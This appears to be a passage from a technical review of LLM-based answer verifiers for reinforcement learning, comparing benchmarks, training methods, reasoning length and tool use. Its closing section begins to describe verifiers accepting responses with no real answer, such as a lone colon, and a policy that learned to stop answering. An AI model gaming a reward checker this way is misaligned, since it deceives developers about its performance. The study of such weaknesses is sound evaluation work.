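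The judge prompt in VerifyBench (Yan et al.) already tells the judge not to verify the answer itself and to rely only on the reference. The results for GPT-4o suggest that this instruction helps somewhat but doesn't guarantee that the judge complies. Lee and colleagues propose fine-tuning judges on examples where the reference contradicts what they know, but don't test this.

### When the judge has no answer of its own

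A judge can also follow a wrong reference too readily. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an AI agent puts into a function call, such as the ID of a rental car. The team gave each judge a short reference naming the correct value, then changed only that value to a wrong one.

On two benchmarks with mistakes from real models, all four judges followed the changed reference answer. Their acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points. The judges were harder to mislead on a third benchmark with wrong values generated by rule, where acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points.

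The two studies are easier to reconcile if a judge is more likely to follow the reference when it is less confident in its own answer. A model learns basic science in training but not the ID of a particular rental car, so a wrong ID is unlikely to conflict with anything it has learned. Mathematics falls in between. A judge may be confident that a set of 19 elements has 524,288 subsets, but it is less likely to have a confident answer to a hard competition problem before it starts to reason. This explanation is a guess, because neither study tested mathematical answers in reinforcement learning, and Ma and colleagues did not include the strongest general-purpose models.

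### What an override does to the reward

A judge that overrides the reference can repair a wrong answer key or punish a right answer. Suppose that a share w of the references are wrong, and the judge would solve a share c of the questions correctly, whether or not the reference is right. If it always used its own answer instead of the reference, it would repair a share cw of the questions and spoil a share (1 − c)(1 − w). The net gain is

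$$cw - (1 - c)(1 - w) = c - (1 - w)$$

so overriding helps only if the judge is right more often than the references are. With 5% of references wrong and a judge that solves 60% of the questions, it would repair 3 questions in 100 and spoil 38. Real judges override less often, mainly where they are confident, so the actual tradeoff should be better than this. A strong judge might improve a poor set of easy science questions, but on hard mathematics a small judge should almost always follow the reference.

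The damage also depends on whether the policy ever gives the wrong reference answer. The policy will rarely match an absurd reference, so a verifier that follows the reference will usually reject every response, and under GRPO the policy then learns nothing from that question. A believable wrong reference is more dangerous because it may match a mistake the policy often makes. After plausible swaps on SciQ, even Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 59% of the true answers, accepted 97% of the wrong answers that matched the reference.

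Accuracy on clean references cannot reveal these differences. With the original SciQ references, GPT-4o scored 98.5% and GPT-5 scored 97.6%. With randomly swapped references, GPT-4o fell to 49.8% and GPT-5 only to 95.3%. If a judge rejects a right answer because of a false belief, a clean benchmark counts the error but doesn't separate it from other false negatives.

### Wrong and incomplete references

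A judge that strictly follows an incomplete reference can reject correct answers, even if nothing in the reference is false. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) measures this effect for factual questions. Among 624 answers, 5 reference-based verdicts were too lenient and 66 were too strict, and most of the strict errors occurred where the reference was incomplete. For 26 answers that people judged correct but the reference-based labels marked as incorrect, language-model judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

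*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer but does harm when it gives one of many. Most mathematics questions in RLVR have a single answer, though it can take many forms, so incomplete references should be less common there than for factual questions. The figures for factual questions are therefore a poor guide to mathematics training data. Faulty references do occur in mathematics data, since VerifierBench has a label for damaged questions and references, but we can't tell from the label how common they are. Benchmarks may also be cleaner than training sets, because Yan and colleagues dropped items that annotators marked as unsuitable.

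### How a benchmark could test this

VerifyBench (Yan et al.) would be easy to adapt because each question has one correct and one incorrect response. A developer could replace the reference with the final answer from the incorrect response and rerun the verifier on both responses. Most of the new references would be believable, since real models made the mistakes. The human labels would mostly swap, so the test would need little new annotation.

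The results should include separate acceptance rates for responses that match the wrong reference and for true answers that contradict it.

Swapped references test only the case in which the judge knows the right answer and the reference is wrong. To test the opposite case, the developer could have the judge solve each question without a reference, select the questions it gets wrong, and measure how often it rejects correct responses to them when given the correct reference. Comparing this false-negative rate with the rate on similar questions that the judge solves would show how much the judge's own wrong answers increase its rejections of correct responses. This test matters most for training on hard questions, which the judge often gets wrong.

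A verifier could also flag suspected errors in the reference answer separately from its verdict. The developer could then have it follow the reference when assigning rewards and send the flagged questions to a person for review. This would use the verifier's knowledge to find bad references without letting its factual errors change the reward.

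## Do small trained verifiers beat general-purpose models?

Small trained verifiers easily beat general-purpose models of the same size when both have to give an immediate verdict. Against the strongest general-purpose models, they do best on benchmarks that their own developers built and usually match or lose to them on others. Their main advantage is that they use less compute, because they can give a verdict in a single token, while a general-purpose judge often writes hundreds.

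### How developers train them

A developer fine-tunes an ordinary language model on tens of thousands of questions, references and responses, each with a verdict attached. The main trained verifiers differ most in where those verdicts came from:

| Verifier | Parameters | Training examples | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify | 0.5 to 32 billion | 43,204 | GPT-4o, partly checked by people |
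| Su and colleagues' verifier | 7 billion | 160,000 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| CompassVerifier | 3, 7 and 32 billion | 96,832 | Mostly DeepSeek-V3, guided by people's notes on errors |

For xVerify, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge every response in the VAR dataset twice, with two different prompts. In the training set, people then labelled only responses to the harder mathematics questions and those on which the two verdicts differed. The team fine-tuned 14 models from five families on the training set. Accuracy on the test set stopped improving beyond 7 billion parameters, which they attribute to overfitting. Other teams have mostly tested the versions with up to 9 billion parameters.

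Su and colleagues collected their examples from a policy during its training, which answered each of 40,000 questions four times. The responses varied in quality and format as the policy changed, as they do when the verifier is later used. The team relied on the 72-billion-parameter judge's agreement with GPT-4o rather than checking its verdicts by hand. On a chance-corrected scale, agreement was above 0.86 for mathematics and above 0.88 for other subjects, which is reassuring, though both judges could still make the same mistakes.

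General-Verifier, from a 2025 project called General-Reasoner, has no score to compare with those of the other verifiers, because *CompassVerifier*, Zheng and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues all leave it out of their results. *CompassVerifier* lists it among the small verifiers that learned from larger models, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as able to reason to some extent about equivalence across subjects.

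### What the extra data adds to CompassVerifier

CompassVerifier's base training set consists of the 54,420 responses in the VerifierBench pool that DeepSeek-V3 judged consistently. The team then expanded this set in several ways.

To help with formulas, they put each reference answer into a standard form and had DeepSeek-V3 write one to three equivalent versions, for example by rearranging the symbols or turning a fraction into a decimal. A computer algebra system checked that the versions were equivalent, and experts reviewed some of them. This produced 18,118 examples.

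The team turned its catalogue of error patterns into templates, each specifying what the question demands and what kind of error the response makes. DeepSeek-V3 used these templates to write the 24,294 error-driven examples, many of which are borderline cases.

The team also varied the prompts so that the verifier would not depend on one wording. They collected prompts for over 20 types of task, had a language model paraphrase and restructure them, and mixed the versions at random during training. For long responses, they cut off parts of the reasoning or changed the tags around it.

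Here is how much the 7-billion-parameter model gained on VerifierBench (in %):

| Training data | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 57.9 | 42.1 |
| Base set | 84.0 | 79.8 |
| Base set and formula variants | 86.7 | 82.8 |
| Base set and error-driven examples | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| Base set and both additions | 87.5 | 83.4 |

The base set accounts for about 26 of the 30 points gained. The two additions overlap, adding 2.7 and 2.4 points separately but only 3.5 together, although the paper calls them synergistic. The team did not try adding the same number of ordinary examples, so some of the gain may come from having more data. They also did not test the prompt variation separately.

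On formulas, training mainly reduced how many correct answers the model rejected. The same kind of calculation from accuracy and F1 as before gives between 93 and 120 correct formulas in VerifierBench. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted about 18 of them and CompassVerifier-7B about 78. But both models accepted nearly the same number of wrong formulas, between 57 and 85, which is at least a quarter of the wrong formulas in the set.

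The training therefore seems to have taught the model to recognise correct formulas in unfamiliar forms, but not to reject more of the wrong ones. This fits the formula data, which consists of equivalent versions, with no near misses such as a formula with one wrong sign. The false-positive rate is probably lower on ordinary responses, since these items are disputed. Still, a developer who trains a policy on formula-heavy questions should measure that rate before relying on the verifier.

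### Scores across benchmarks

The most striking result for a small verifier is on VerifierBench, where CompassVerifier-3B beats GPT-4.1 by 10.6 F1 points (80.4% to 69.8%). Its lead in accuracy is only 3.9 points. Most of the F1 gap comes from mathematics, where CompassVerifier-3B leads by 29 points, against two to six in the other three subject areas. GPT-4.1 also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. CompassVerifier normally works this way, but a developer using GPT-4.1 could let it reason first.

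Zheng and colleagues let the general-purpose models reason. The table combines their results for three benchmarks with Yan and colleagues' results for VerifyBench (accuracy in %):

| Model | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifyBench (Yan et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 84.9 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.4 | 88.6 | 77.0 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | – | 81.2 | 95.9 |
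| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6 | 85.2 | 75.0 | 92.4 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.9 | 88.3 | 78.0 | 92.6 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 82.4 | 86.6 | 76.9 | 90.0 |
| xVerify-8B | 78.0 | 83.2 | 75.2 | 92.0 |

When allowed to reason, GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking both outscore CompassVerifier-32B on VerifierBench, a benchmark from CompassVerifier's own developers. CompassVerifier-3B easily beats Qwen2.5-72B when both give immediate verdicts, but only matches it with reasoning allowed, which is still impressive for a model with 1/24 as many parameters.

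General-purpose models lead more clearly on VerifyBench (Yan et al.), where Qwen3-32B scores 95.8% and gpt-oss-120b 95.85%, against 92.55% for CompassVerifier-32B. On its 2,000 responses, gpt-oss-120b makes about 83 mistakes and CompassVerifier-32B about 149. Even Qwen3-8B scores higher than CompassVerifier-32B, at 94.0%. VerifyBench contains ordinary responses, so it is probably a better guide to a typical training batch than the disputed sets.

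Su and colleagues' verifier is the exception among the trained models. It also scores 94.0% on VerifyBench (Yan et al.), higher than its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B. On expressions, it scores 95.4%, the highest in the comparison, ahead of gpt-oss-120b (94.8%) and CompassVerifier-7B (88.6%), although its training included no special formula data.

Its result on VerifyBench-Hard is less certain. Yan and colleagues report 72.2%, but the average of their scores for the four answer types, weighted by number of items, is 66.6%. This average matches the reported overall score for every other trained verifier, so this row probably contains an error. *CompassVerifier* reports 82.4% for the same model on this set.

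On VerifyBench-Hard, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B tie at 87.9%, and GPT-5 is about two points ahead of CompassVerifier-32B in Zheng and colleagues' tests. On SCI-VerifyBench, GPT-5 leads CompassVerifier-32B by 7 points and xVerify-8B by 10. The 7-point lead is less certain because later papers report 85–86% for CompassVerifier-32B on the same benchmark.

### How much does a verifier gain on its own benchmark?

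A verifier's developers usually draw its training and test data from the same collection of responses and label both by the same conventions. This should raise the verifier's score on their benchmark even if no test item appears in the training data. One check is whether its lead over the same competing model shrinks on another team's benchmark.

For xVerify, GPT-4o can serve as the rival. The table compares accuracy on VAR's generalization set with accuracy on VerifyBench (Yan et al.), with the lead over GPT-4o in brackets:

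| Model | VAR generalization set | VerifyBench (Yan et al.) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.18 | 93.15 |
| xVerify-8B | 96.49 (+0.31) | 91.95 (−1.20) |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 96.27 (+0.09) | 90.35 (−2.80) |
| xVerify-0.5B | 95.53 (−0.65) | 82.50 (−10.65) |

The smallest xVerify model nearly matches GPT-4o on its developers' data but makes about two and a half times as many mistakes on VerifyBench (Yan et al.). The mix of answer types doesn't explain this, because on multiple-choice questions alone the model is slightly ahead of GPT-4o on the developers' generalization set but eight points behind on VerifyBench. The larger versions lose much less accuracy on VerifyBench, so they seem to have learned more of the general skill of checking answers.

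The generalization set has new questions but shares most of the response models, the prompts and the labelling guidelines with the training set. Some of those guidelines differ from other teams'. When a response gave a clear answer and then broke off during a final check, VAR's annotators judged the answer, whereas VerifierBench's rule is to label truncated responses Invalid. VAR also requires names, places and dates to match the reference exactly, which may be one reason xVerify-8B accepted only about 24 of at least 83 correct short-text answers on VerifierBench.

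CompassVerifier shows a similar pattern against other trained verifiers (lead in accuracy points):

| Benchmark | CompassVerifier-7B over xVerify-8B | CompassVerifier-7B over Su and colleagues' verifier |
|---|---|---|
| VerifierBench (its own) | +6.7 | +9.0 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | +4.9 | +5.7 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | +1.1 | – |
| VerifyBench (Yan et al.) | −0.2 | −2.3 |

Its lead is largest on its own benchmark and disappears on VerifyBench (Yan et al.). CompassVerifier-32B's lead over Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, also shrinks, from 7.3 points on VerifierBench to 3.1 on VerifyBench-Hard and 0.2 on VerifyBench (Yan et al.).

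These comparisons suggest that verifiers do better on benchmarks built by their own teams, but they can't show exactly how much better. VerifierBench has many sequences and multi-part answers, which CompassVerifier handles well, so some of its extra lead there comes from more accurate verification. Gaps between verifiers also tend to be wider on hard test sets. Running CompassVerifier on VAR to see whether xVerify overtakes it would be a better test, but none of these teams did this.

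VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard both consist of responses selected because they confused general-purpose models, which favors trained verifiers in general. This probably helps explain why, in Yan and colleagues' tests, xVerify-8B beats GPT-4o by 10.5 points on VerifyBench-Hard but loses to it on the ordinary set.

The filter also inflates CompassVerifier's apparent gain from training. The 32-billion-parameter version scores 27 points more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on VerifierBench, but that model was one of the judges whose disagreements determined the test items. The gain is 11 points on VerifyBench-Hard, whose items Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not help select. The 7-billion-parameter version still gains 23 points there, so training helps the smaller model more.

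In tests by Zheng and colleagues, their SCI-Verifier-8B beats CompassVerifier-32B by three points on VerifierBench, even though CompassVerifier's own team built that benchmark. It also scores within about a point and a half of GPT-5 on all three benchmarks in the tests, two of which other teams built. Unlike xVerify, it writes out some reasoning before giving a verdict, so its success is not evidence that verifiers can skip reasoning.

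### What a verdict costs

In Zheng and colleagues' tests on VerifierBench, xVerify and CompassVerifier generated one token per verdict. The general-purpose models generated more, with averages of 203 tokens for GPT-5, 551 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2,439 for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 5,044 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. To judge a batch of 4,096 responses, CompassVerifier would generate 4,096 tokens and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking about 10 million. Yan and colleagues point out that a judge with such long outputs can use as much compute as the policy uses to generate its responses.

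The saving is smaller than these counts suggest, because every verifier also has to process the response, which averages 2,980 tokens in SCI-VerifyBench. Models process input much faster than they generate output, but a 32-billion-parameter verifier still does a lot of computation before producing its single token. CompassVerifier also generated 160 to 210 tokens per verdict on SCI-VerifyBench, so developers should check that their setup produces a one-token verdict.

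Some general-purpose models also need fairly little compute. On SCI-VerifyBench, gpt-oss-120b generated only 110 tokens per verdict and was three points more accurate than CompassVerifier-32B. It needs more memory, but it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

Chen and colleagues timed the models on identical GPUs with 200 responses per question type. Every xVerify model averaged under 100 seconds and every other judge model took longer, although the largest models in both groups ran on two GPUs. They also paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to judge the 6,122 test items, or $20.15 when it reasoned first. At the lower rate, judging the 5.3 million responses in *DeepSeek-R1*'s main run would cost about $11,000, and more if the responses were longer. A large laboratory could easily afford that, but a small team might not want to pay it for every experiment.

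### What happens with an unfamiliar prompt

Chen and colleagues used one prompt for all of xVerify's training and testing. This probably explains why xVerify could not follow the VerifyBench (Yan et al.) prompt at all when the CompassVerifier team tried it. A developer can avoid the problem by using the original prompt, but then can't expect xVerify to obey added instructions such as "reject unsimplified answers".

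CompassVerifier's varied prompts made it more robust, but not fully robust. With the prompt from VerifyBench (Yan et al.), the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 89.7% to 86.8% on VerifyBench-Hard. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it rejected about 100 of the 291 correct responses instead of about 70, and still accepted about 33 wrong ones. With Zheng and colleagues' altered prompt, the 3-billion-parameter version lost seven points.

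A partial failure like this can be harder to notice than xVerify's. A developer sees at once when a verifier returns no valid verdict, but if it rejects more correct answers, training continues with a weaker signal and the developer may blame the policy or the questions.

### Choosing a verifier

A small trained verifier is a reasonable choice when a run needs millions of verdicts, computing power is limited, and the answers are mostly multiple choice, numbers or short text. The developer should keep the prompt the verifier was trained with. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for example, scores final answers with CompassVerifier-3B and its released prompt.

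A small, older general-purpose model that gives immediate verdicts is harder to justify. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, for both training rewards and evaluation on several question sets. On VerifyBench (Yan et al.), that model scores 73.1%, while CompassVerifier-3B scores 90.0% with less than half the parameters. The paper's judge sees the predicted answer without the reasoning, which should make its task easier, and two other judges rechecked some of the results. Even so, a trained verifier would probably have been more accurate and used less compute.

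A strong general-purpose model makes more sense when the answers include many formulas, when the developer has unusual rules about units or rounding, or when the run is small enough that cost hardly matters. The developer can write these rules into the prompt and revise them after seeing mistakes, but a trained verifier may ignore them.

Published rankings depend heavily on who built the benchmark, so a developer should compare two or three candidate verifiers on responses from the policy being trained. About 400 wrong responses are enough to measure a 5% false-positive rate to within roughly two points. This test would reveal a verifier that accepts a quarter of wrong formulas, which an overall accuracy score can easily hide.

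## Does it help to let a verifier reason before it decides?

Reasoning helps most when a verifier has to transform an answer before comparing it, for example by expanding a product or converting a unit. Reasoning beyond a few hundred tokens rarely improves accuracy, and some verifiers do worse if they reason at all.

### Eight tokens or four thousand

Li et al. ran 15 verifiers on VerifyBench under four conditions. The verifier always saw the question and the reference answer, along with either the full response or only the final answer from the response's last box. It could write up to 8 tokens or up to about 4,000.

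| Verifier sees | Output limit | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted answer | 8 tokens | Accuracy: xVerify-9B 89.1%, Qwen2.5-14B 75.5% |
| Full response | 8 tokens | Accuracy: xVerify-9B 91.0%, Qwen2.5-14B 84.1% |
| Extracted answer | 4,000 tokens | Trained verifiers still lead in accuracy; one of them, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepts 94.0% of correct answers |
| Full response | 4,000 tokens | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B 91.1%, xVerify-9B 90.9%, Qwen2.5-14B 84.8% |

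An eight-token output limit leaves room for a verdict but not for reasoning. Within that limit, the Qwen3 models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models (smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) and two trained verifiers that always reason gave no valid verdict. A developer who set this limit by mistake might not notice at first. If the training code counted a missing verdict as a rejection, every response would receive zero reward and the policy would learn nothing.

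The xVerify and Qwen2.5 models are direct-judgment verifiers, so a higher token limit doesn't make them reason. With full responses, the accuracy of each xVerify model changed by less than 0.2 points between the two limits. Accuracy depended more on whether the verifier saw the full response or only the extracted answer. With a limit of 8 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in mathematics was 50.6% on extracted answers and 78.4% on full responses, possibly because the full response explains symbols and units that the extracted answer leaves out.

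The experiment therefore compares models that reason with other models that don't, and never tests the same model both ways. The best reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, practically ties with the best non-reasoning model, but the other reasoning models scored lower, with Qwen3-32B at 84.7% and the three distilled models at 77–83%. All the verifiers used xVerify's own prompt, which probably put the other verifiers at a disadvantage.

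### Strict and lenient verifiers

Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are strict and general-purpose models lenient. The strict ones accept few wrong answers but reject correct ones in unfamiliar forms, while the lenient ones do the reverse. The published scores allow a rough check. The subject-by-subject arithmetic used earlier for biology and physics suggests that the overall scores cover about 3,240 responses, 1,693 of them correct. The last three columns follow from those counts, for full responses and the long limit:

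| Verifier | Reasons first? | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | No | 90.1% | 5% | 15% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 91.1% | 12% | 6% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 84.7% | 21% | 10% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 81.9% | 31% | 6% | 0.63 |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 79.0% | 36% | 7% | 0.57 |

General-Verifier, which the other comparisons leave out, was trained as a verifier but is the most lenient of the five. Leniency in this test therefore seems to be linked to reasoning at least as much as to a lack of verifier training.

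Nearly two thirds of xVerify-8B's false negatives are in mathematics, where it rejects 44% of correct responses and Qwen3-14B rejects 20%. In chemistry, both reject about 4%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps with algebra and makes little difference when the verifier only has to recognize a name or a formula. In a talk about the benchmark, Li and colleagues showed two correct responses that a verifier had rejected. One was a probability that matched the reference after simplifying a fraction, and the other was a physics answer inside a long derivation. A verifier could accept both without solving the problem again.

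xVerify-8B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same J, but xVerify-8B's rewards would be more reliable on hard questions. If only 10% of the responses were correct, about 66% of its rewards would go to correct answers, compared with 47% of Qwen3-14B's.

The team recommends combining the two kinds, with a lenient general-purpose model as a first filter and a strict trained verifier as a second. A response would have to pass both, so the combination would accept fewer wrong answers but reject at least as many correct ones as the strict verifier alone. The trained verifier should run first because it takes less compute. The final verdicts would be the same, and the general-purpose model would have fewer responses to check.

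The recall figures for xVerify-0.5B and xVerify-9B switch places between the 8-token and 4,000-token tables, both in the preprint and in the version the AAAI conference published in 2026, so neither model's recall is usable in this comparison.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B probably contain an error too. Its recall falls from 93.7% with the short limit to 75.9% with the long one, which is odd for a model that gives its verdict immediately. Its accuracy in chemistry and physics is the same in both tables to two decimal places. In physics, the short-limit figures imply that it rejected 16 correct responses and accepted 117 wrong ones, while the long-limit figures imply 117 and 16. The mathematics counts also nearly swap, from 29 and 189 with the short limit to 190 and 31 with the long one. One of the tables probably has false positives and false negatives switched, so the drop in recall is not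 good evidence that a longer limit makes a verifier stricter. The reasoning models appear in only one of these tables, so their results can't be checked this way.

### Training a verifier to reason briefly

Zheng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of reasoning and direct judgment. They gave models of different sizes two nearly identical grading prompts, one asking for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict and the other asking only for the verdict. Reasoning consistently improved accuracy on VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard. They also trained verifiers on the same data with and without reasoning, and those trained without reasoning did substantially worse.

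Their own verifier, SCI-Verifier, starts from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3. Its training data consists of about 14,000 examples, and training has two stages:

1. Fine-tuning on short reasoning: larger models judge the training examples and write out their reasoning. The team discards poor traces and keeps only short, well-structured ones. If the larger model is a reasoning model, they keep only the summary it writes after it has finished thinking.
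2. Reinforcement learning: the verifier earns a reward when its verdict matches the label. The algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, skips examples that are too easy or too hard. Outputs above a set length incur a growing penalty. The team also uses equal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, since otherwise the verifier could gain by favoring the more common label.

Combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning worked best, especially on other teams' benchmarks. Fine-tuning alone gave fairly good results, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model worked poorly. A public dataset of more than 180,000 examples worked reasonably well for fine-tuning but brought only limited gains in reinforcement learning, which the team attributes to the dataset's uneven quality.

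Fine-tuning on the larger models' complete reasoning did not improve accuracy over the short traces, and it made the verifier's outputs much longer. Zheng and colleagues argue that a few fixed checks are enough because checking whether two answers match is simpler than solving the problem. Their fine-tuning settings limit each example to 1,024 tokens, which may also have contributed to the result. If the same limit applied in this comparison, it would have cut off many of the complete traces, some perhaps before the verdict.

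Reasoning doesn't help every verifier. Feng and colleagues ran CompassVerifier, which normally answers in one token, both ways (accuracy in %):

| Verifier | VerifyBench (Yan et al.) | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-7B, direct | 93.5 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| CompassVerifier-7B, reasoning | 93.5 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, direct | 96.3 | 88.9 | 85.3 |
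| CompassVerifier-32B, reasoning | 95.9 | 86.5 | 85.5 |

Reasoning lowered the scores of both CompassVerifier versions by more than two points on VerifyBench-Hard and never raised them by more than 0.2 points anywhere. CompassVerifier was trained to give a verdict at once, so it has had little training in reasoning first. A developer should therefore use a verifier in the mode it was trained for and not assume that asking it to reason will improve its verdicts.

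### Why longer reasoning did not win

On SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues found almost no relation between how much a model wrote and how accurate it was (accuracy in %):

| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | General questions | All five fields | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 87.6 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 491 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 74.6 | 90.4 | 84.9 | 385 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.8 | 67.8 | 89.0 | 81.2 | 110 |
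| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 75.4 | 63.6 | 82.2 | 78.2 | 685 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 76.2 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 1,715 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 76.4 | 61.0 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 4,601 |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8 | 55.6 | 83.0 | 75.2 | 1 |

Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote about 4,600 tokens per verdict and was only half a point more accurate than xVerify-8B, which wrote one token. The team concludes that reasoning models have no clear advantage over chat models at this task. This is consistent with their finding that reasoning improves accuracy, because the chat models in this comparison also reasoned before giving a verdict, though they wrote less.

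The clearest comparison is between the two Qwen3-30B-A3B models, which share a family and size. Averaged over SCI-VerifyBench, VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard, the chat version (Instruct) scores 85.2% with about 820 tokens, and the reasoning version (Thinking) scores 85.3% with about 2,130. Both versions reason before deciding, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning, and the extra 1,300 tokens raised the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

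The averages combine subjects with different results. Compared with xVerify-8B, Qwen3-235B-A22B is 5.4 points better in physics and 3.6 points better in mathematics, but 9.2 points worse on general questions. The Thinking model is slightly ahead of the Instruct model in mathematics and physics and behind it on general questions. In physics, the verifier may have to rearrange a formula, while many general questions only require it to recognize the same name in a different sentence. Long reasoning about a name may give the model more chances to treat the reference answer as possibly wrong or apply a made-up requirement, though Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

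A verifier also can't determine by reasoning alone which convention to apply, which may partly explain GPT-5's low scores on the rewritten reference answers in mathematics and physics. The prompts that produced these rewrites allow approximations, such as x − x³/6 for sin x, and a verifier that works carefully through the algebra will find that the two are not equal. SCI-Verifier does much better on the rewrites, but it was trained on data from the same procedure, so its lead is evidence for combining reasoning with training on the benchmark's conventions rather than for reasoning alone.

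The ranking in this table is also less certain than the token counts, because scores on SCI-VerifyBench vary widely between papers. Feng and colleagues report a score for gpt-oss-20b that is almost 15 points higher than the one Zheng and colleagues report, a larger difference than the whole range in the table.

### Letting the verifier run code

Written reasoning is unreliable for arithmetic. A model can make a mistake when it multiplies out 2^19 or compares two matrices with hundreds of entries, but a program will do both correctly. CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B, the verifier from Feng and colleagues, first decides whether it needs its Python interpreter or unit converter. If it does, it writes the code or conversion request, a separate program runs it, and the verifier reads the result before giving its verdict.

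Like SCI-Verifier, it was trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning used 29,339 examples of tool use that ended in the right verdict. The examples left out the internal reasoning, and none was longer than 200 tokens. When the team skipped fine-tuning, accuracy dropped sharply because the model made faulty tool calls and got stuck repeating them.

For the second stage, the team needed hard examples. OpenAI's o3 wrote new ones modeled on existing hard cases, the verifier attempted them, and the team kept those it got wrong. Four rounds produced 9,456 examples. The reward depended on both the verdict and the use of tools:

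| | Used a tool | Used no tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

This reward always favors calling a tool. If the verifier is right with probability p either way, its expected reward is 1.5p with a tool and 1.5p − 0.5 without one, so even an unnecessary call on a multiple-choice question adds half a point. Training lasted only 60 steps and the finished model writes an average of 95 tokens per verdict, so unnecessary calls don't seem to have added much computation, but a longer run might need a small penalty for each call.

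The same incentive makes one of the team's results harder to interpret. Accuracy on examples where the verifier used a tool rose from 76.9% before reinforcement learning to 90.0% afterward. The team takes this as evidence that the verifier learned to use tools better, but it may also have started calling tools on easier examples, which would raise accuracy without any improvement in skill.

The overall scores are strong nonetheless (accuracy in %, all from Feng and colleagues' tests):

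| Verifier | How it decides | VerifyBench (Yan et al.) | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | Reasoning and tools | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 | 95 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 96.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 207 |
| CoSineVerifier-32B | Direct | 95.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 1 |
| CoSineVerifier-4B | Direct | 95.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Reasoning | 94.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 870 |

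The tool-using verifier started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Training raised its accuracy by seven to eight points on the two harder benchmarks and shortened its output by almost 90%. The trained verifier also beats the direct-judgment version with eight times as many parameters. It is unclear how much of this comes from the tools, because the team did not train a version without tools in the same two stages. The direct-judgment version with 4 billion parameters started from a different model and had no reinforcement learning.

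A verifier can use code to check calculations, but code can't resolve questions of convention. In the earlier example of two people sharing a job, Python can calculate the gap between the exact answer and the reference, but the verifier still has to decide whether the gap matters.

### Paying in tokens or in parameters

At the average response length in SCI-VerifyBench, a policy generates about 12 million tokens for a batch of 4,096 responses. To judge that batch, Qwen3-235B-A22B would generate 19 million tokens, SCI-Verifier-8B would generate 2 million, and CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B would generate about 0.4 million at its average output length.

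A small verifier that reasons first can take less computation than a large one that gives a one-token verdict. SCI-Verifier-8B, which reasons, and CoSineVerifier-32B, answering directly, score almost the same, with 90.3% and 90.0% on VerifyBench-Hard and 86.3% and 86.4% on SCI-VerifyBench, though each team tested its own model. A model's computation grows roughly with its parameter count times the number of tokens it reads and writes. By that measure, the 32B model does over three times as much work to read an average response and write one token as the 8B model does to read it and write 491. Writing a token is slower than reading one, so the 8B model saves less time than this suggests. It may save none on some systems, so a developer should time both models.

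Many verdicts need no reasoning, and AutoVerifier, from Zhao and colleagues, already uses fixed programs for some of them. A developer could go further by sending multiple-choice answers and names to a direct-judgment verifier, and only formulas, units and calculations to one that reasons or runs code. The results by subject suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly, and might raise it on general questions. They don't show whether a policy could get either kind of verifier to accept trivial text as a correct answer, which matters as much as accuracy when choosing a verifier for training.

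## Can trivial text make a verifier accept a wrong answer?

Many model-based verifiers accept responses that contain no answer, such as a single colon or the word "Solution". Some of the judges most prone to this error score above 90% on a verifier benchmark. A few trained verifiers almost never make it, but published tests cover few recent trained verifiers.

### A policy that stopped answering

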